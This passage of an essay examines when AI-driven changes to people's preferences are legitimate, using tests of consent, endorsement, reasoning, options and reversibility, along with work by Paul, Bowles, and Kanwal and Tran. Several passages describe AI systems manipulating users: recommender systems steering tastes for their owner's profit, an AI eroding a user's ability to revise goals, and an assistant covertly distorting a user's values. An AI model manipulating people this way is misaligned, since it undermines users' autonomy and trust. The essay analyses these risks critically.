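A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing videos about it. Finley never went looking for jazz, and the system is designed more for its owner's profit than for Finley's interests, but no one coerced Finley. Ammann thinks this change is only partly legitimate. Maria's case is similar if her old wishes faded without her noticing, since nobody coerced her and she didn't set out to want less.

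Judging a change by the process behind it avoids choosing between Maria's old and new preferences, each of which is better by its own standard. It also lets a government object to a change without deciding whether careers are worth wanting. Even a legitimate process can end badly, though. The widow who trained her appetite directed the change herself, but she still needs food.

### Five tests

Ammann offers self-direction as a starting point, not a full account of legitimacy. There are at least five more specific tests of whether a change is legitimate:

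- **Consent beforehand:** the person knowingly agreed to the change.
- **Endorsement afterwards:** the person is glad of the change once it has happened.
- **Own reasoning:** the person changed their mind by weighing the reasons for themselves.
- **Decent options:** the person had a decent range of options while the preference was changing.
- **Reversibility:** the person can go back to the old preference.

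People often want help to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommendation systems shouldn't rule out changing preferences, because in many situations users consent to it. But consent can reduce a person's later freedom, a problem that *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) calls the autonomy trap. Suppose a man with burnout lets an app make him slightly less ambitious for a month. When the month ends, the app offers to continue, and he accepts because he is now less ambitious. After a year of renewals, he has given up plans that he would never have agreed to give up at the start.

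Endorsement after a change is easier to obtain, because the change itself can produce it. Elsa is probably glad that she joined the cult. Pettigrew gives a less sinister counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about 40, but there would be no risk if she waited three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have meant having a different child, but this future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

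Requiring approval both before and after seems safer, but Pettigrew shows that this can fail too. In his example, someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child rates the two possible lives as follows:

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers adopting at both times, but adopting would make them value either life far less. Pettigrew therefore applies his weighted average to nudges, which steer choices without removing options. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, adopting scores (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because it leaves the person's values unchanged. So the government shouldn't nudge this person to adopt.

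The same method would also justify a more worrying nudge. Another person rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would rate parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and remaining childless scores 12. Adopting would still score higher if the future self had only 4 per cent of the weight. A government could therefore use this method to justify nudging people into almost anything, as long as it could make them enthusiastic enough about their new life.

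To judge whether people change through their own reasoning, we need to distinguish reasoning from persuasion. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the tradition of Socrates, which can change people's views while preserving their autonomy. Such inquiry is a good model for a chatbot, but it is too strict as a general test of legitimacy, because some legitimate changes don't come from reasoning. A father, for example, comes to love his adopted daughter without arguing himself into it. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles (1998) compares how people acquire most preferences to how they pick up an accent.

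The options test explains why Maria's change seems more suspect than Daniel's. But a prisoner might come to love mathematics because the prison library has little else, and few people would want to undo that change. A decent range of options doesn't guarantee a legitimate change either, since Elsa may have had savings, friends and a good job when she joined the cult.

Requiring preference changes to be reversible also rules out too much, because people who learn to read can't go back to seeing letters as meaningless shapes. And it offers little protection to someone who no longer wants to go back, such as a gambler who could delete his betting app but doesn't want to. Ruan warns that an AI could act on a person's stated objective while gradually reducing their ability to revise it.

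None of the tests can define legitimacy alone, but they are useful warnings, and different tests suit different kinds of influence. The tests of consent and of a person's own reasoning suit influence by a chatbot or a cult's members, who could ask permission or give reasons. When preferences change because an industry disappears, nobody is in a position to ask permission. The tests of options and reversibility still apply, and an outsider can partly check them by looking at job openings, fees and registration rules.

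AI developers also need to know why a preference changed. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose a field called preference science to study how AI changes people's preferences. They distinguish permissible changes from manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives a technical reason for developers to identify the cause. If people's answers change because they have thought more carefully, a developer might weight older and newer answers differently. If the answers vary at random, the developer needs a training method that tolerates noise.

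### Changes that people cannot evaluate in advance

L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) raises a deeper problem for consent. Suppose Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they are judging as vampires. You can't know what that life is like until you live it, and living it will permanently change what you care about.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes their core preferences. Having a child, emigrating or joining the military can do this. People can't give fully informed consent to such an experience, and anyone who endorses it afterwards has different values from before. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein conclude that whether people are better off by their own judgment sometimes has no unique answer, because they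 might be happy with either choice.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several related replies. For example, Harman thinks that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that if this person really knows what parenthood is like, having a child won't be transformative for her.

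Sarah Moss, another philosopher, defends Paul by pointing out that statistics help people only if they know which group they belong to. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume her own chance is a half. Tom has a similar problem predicting whether he would enjoy life without work. Most American retirees are satisfied with their lives, but he is 40 and his friends still work.

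If Paul is right, consent is less informative, but not worthless. Tom could reasonably agree to try six months without work if he could return to his job afterwards, but automation doesn't come with a trial period. Philosophers disagree about when outsiders may interfere in transformative choices. Farbod Akhlaghi thinks they may interfere only if something outweighs the chooser's right to "revelatory autonomy", and *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) criticises his claim to have discovered such a right. Neither position helps Maria much, because she never had a choice about losing her work.

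### Steering layered preferences

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will change people's preferences and want developers to control how. Under their proposal, Constructive Alignment, an AI is aligned if its influence on how a person's preferences change over time is acceptable. They divide preferences into four layers. Maria might want a quiet evening (a short-term want), try to keep her rent low (a practical goal), still think of herself as a translator (identity) and care about independence (a value).

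The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five constraints. Besides the rules on influence, factual errors and open options, there are inner coherence and reflective endorsement. Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers:

Σ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε

Here Dₜ is the amount of conflict at time t, γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of later conflict, and ε is the most total conflict the AI may allow. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, the person has little wish that things had gone differently.

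Both constraints could favour adaptation. Suppose Maria's identity as a translator conflicts with her quiet life, and her assistant can either help her return to work or encourage her to give up that identity. If γ is 1, the first option would produce yearly conflict of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a total of 10, and the second would produce 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, a total of 5. If ε is 6, only the second is acceptable. Maria might also endorse the result once she had given up that identity. The limit on influence might still protect her, but that depends on the baseline.

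So someone has to choose the limits and the baseline, and these choices determine which way the AI steers people. Kanwal and Tran leave them open, and say alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. If Maria chooses the limits, she will use the preferences she has now. The company that sells the assistant has an interest in keeping her as a customer, and a government may spend less on unemployed people if they are contented.

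Even an AI that could predict every consequence wouldn't solve this problem. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a technically correct decision lacks legitimacy without due process, because people need recognised ways to challenge decisions that affect them. A sensible division of responsibility would let Maria adjust how much her assistant may influence her, within limits that the public has debated and can revise.

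### A campaign to weaken the norm to work

Suppose unemployment has been high for years because AI does most office work, and a government decides to weaken the norm that people should work. Its advertisements show people without jobs coaching football teams and caring for their parents. An AI system writes thousands of versions and sends each household the one most likely to persuade it. The government will judge the campaign by whether unemployed people become more satisfied with their lives.

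There is a good case for changing the norm that people should work. Unemployment hurts people more where this norm is strong, and the norm is hard to defend if it shames people for lacking jobs that don't exist. Leaving it alone isn't neutral, because people learned it in an economy that needed their labour. Bowles points out that harmful norms can last a long time, and gives extreme forms of blood revenge as an example.

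One can object that the campaign gets people to accept their loss. If it works, unemployed people may stop demanding jobs or a share of what AI produces, which would save money for the government that paid for the advertisements. Higher satisfaction could also hide remaining harms, such as poor health or dependence on payments that a later government might cut.

Part of this disagreement is about whom the campaign tries to change. "Your neighbour isn't lazy" is aimed at people with jobs and leaves the neighbour free to want a job. "You don't need a job" encourages unemployed people to stop wanting one. The first message is much easier to defend, but it could still lead unemployed people to want work less if the values around them influence them strongly enough. Bowles describes a study that suggests such influence can be strong. Farmers in a mainly herding tribe valued independence almost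 twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes.

| Test | How the campaign does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Poorly, because people who object still have to live with the new norm | A vote in which unemployed people have a separate say |
| Endorsement afterwards | Probably well, but people might also have endorsed the old norm | Comparison with similar towns that had no campaign |
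| Own reasoning | Poorly, if the AI picks whatever works on each household | One public set of messages, with the evidence behind them |
| Decent options | Poorly, while there are few jobs | Real job offers before the campaign starts |
| Reversibility | Uncertain, because one person can't restore a norm | An end date, and training places that stay open |

Consent is difficult because a norm can't change only for the people who agree. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies how to derive a society's consent from its members' attitudes. Two of its principles are that an option needs enough support and that society shouldn't consent to an option when a clearly better one exists. In a town of 100 voters, 8 of them unemployed, 60 could approve the campaign without any of the unemployed doing so. If the government could afford a job guarantee like the one in Gramatneusiedl, that might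 be clearly better than the campaign.

The use of AI is another reason to expect objections. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias, including bias from companies and governments. The remaining 82 per cent didn't necessarily approve of it.

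The order of events matters most for the options test. If the government first offers everyone a worthwhile job and then tells them there is no shame in refusing it, a refusal is good evidence of what a person wants. If it campaigns against the shame first, it may later cite low demand as a reason not to provide the jobs. A government that wants to reduce shame should therefore start with the jobs, or at least openly keep trying to create them. If it can't create them, it can still argue publicly against blaming the unemployed, but it shouldn't treat their contentment as proof that they no longer need anything.

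### Economies changed preferences long before AI

Economists traditionally treated preferences as fixed. Bowles traces this habit to Thomas Hobbes, who asked readers to imagine people springing out of the earth like mushrooms, already full-grown. Bowles identifies five ways in which markets and other economic institutions shape preferences:

1. They affect how people interpret a choice, so people may choose differently in a market than elsewhere, even with the same options.
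2. They offer rewards that can strengthen or weaken people's own motivation.
3. They influence which norms survive, for example by determining whether people deal with each other once or repeatedly.
4. They determine what tasks people do all day.
5. They change how children and adults learn values, for example through schools.

The effect of tasks is especially relevant to AI. Bowles describes a Swedish study by Robert Karasek of workers whose jobs changed between 1968 and 1974, when firms were experimenting with job design. Workers whose jobs became more passive grew more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active grew more active. An engineer who now only approves an AI's designs might likewise become more passive outside work, even if he keeps his salary and title.

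People can also lose a norm without anyone deciding to abolish it. In the highlands of Peru in the early twentieth century, households had a duty to work on their village's roads and irrigation. When many men left to work in distant mines, they began sending money instead. Richer peasants sold their crops in faraway markets and depended less on their neighbours. Eventually the village could no longer enforce the duty, and the custom declined.

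Bowles warned that the evidence for most of the five effects would not convince a confirmed sceptic. Later experiments gave some support. In *Endogenous Social Preferences*, Carpenter (2005) found that people cared less about others in more anonymous settings, and that market competition made them less socially minded. In 2017, Kranton wrote in *The Devil is in the Details* that economists had almost caught up with Bowles.

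The problem is therefore older than AI. But an AI system can influence people's preferences and respond to the results, whereas the mines didn't monitor what each villager wanted and adjust their offer.

Bowles argues that one person's preferences affect other people, as when a taste for smoking harms those nearby, and that contracts don't cover most of these effects. Markets can therefore produce harmful preferences much as they produce pollution, a problem similar to Gans's meaning externality. Bowles concludes that the public has an interest in economic arrangements that people usually consider private, just as it has an interest in how schools shape children.

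### What to ask of assistants, developers and governments

Suppose 500 translation agencies each replace one translator with software. No single agency noticeably changes Maria's prospects, but together they remove 500 jobs. Their customers want cheaper translations, and the software's developer wants to sell licences. None of them intends Maria to stop wanting skilled work, and none could have prevented that alone.

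One response is that alignment should cover only a system's own conduct. On this view, the translation software should translate accurately and follow its user's instructions, and society should deal with unemployment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) considers the similar objection that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every negative effect of AI. It also mentions the view that AI is a normal technology whose effects still depend on people and institutions.

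The objection is right about the software. If it refused to translate a hospital leaflet to protect Maria's career, it would harm a patient and make a political decision it had no authority to make. It also can't determine whether one leaflet affects her career.

But aligning each system separately doesn't guarantee a good result for society. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that individually aligned systems can still behave badly as a group. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems, and warns that people could permanently lose influence over their society through many small steps, without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Even if developers use the word more narrowly, somebody still has to be responsible for the combined effects.

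An assistant can be responsible for how it treats the person it serves, including how it responds to preferences that other systems have changed. If it treats Maria's low expectations as final, that is its own conduct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a failure called value judgment distortion, in which an AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect the user's authentic values, for example by giving a confident moral verdict that the user adopts without thinking. If Maria asks whether careers are overrated, her assistant should help her think it through and correct any factual mistakes, without secretly promoting the government's campaign. It can't be expected to rebuild the market for translators.

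A developer can see patterns that no single conversation reveals. It could test whether people who use its assistant give up long-term goals sooner than similar people who don't, and let outside researchers check the results. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions an AI chooses from how designers and institutions set up the interaction, so a developer can't blame the model for a misleading screen. They also think the requirements on a system should grow with its influence. A companion that talks to someone every day for years would therefore need more testing than a tool that translates one leaflet.

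The company that sells the translation software has different duties. It could warn agencies and translators about what the next version will be able to do, so they have time to prepare. Expecting the company to abandon the product for Maria's sake would be unfair, especially if a competitor would release the same thing a month later. A tax on all such companies would avoid that problem, but only a government can impose one.

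Governments also have the most power over people's options. They can fund training, guarantee jobs or incomes, and make it cheap to renew a lapsed professional registration. But a government has its own reasons to prefer citizens who ask for little, so it shouldn't be the only judge of a campaign to change what they want. An independent body that includes unemployed people could review the campaign's messages and stop it if the promised jobs don't appear.

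None of this requires proof of who changed Maria's preferences. A government can pay for a translation course without knowing which of the 500 agencies would have hired her, just as it can rebuild houses after a flood without working out whose emissions caused the rain. It needs better evidence of causes to make particular companies pay, and a tax on the whole industry would need less evidence than a lawsuit against one firm.
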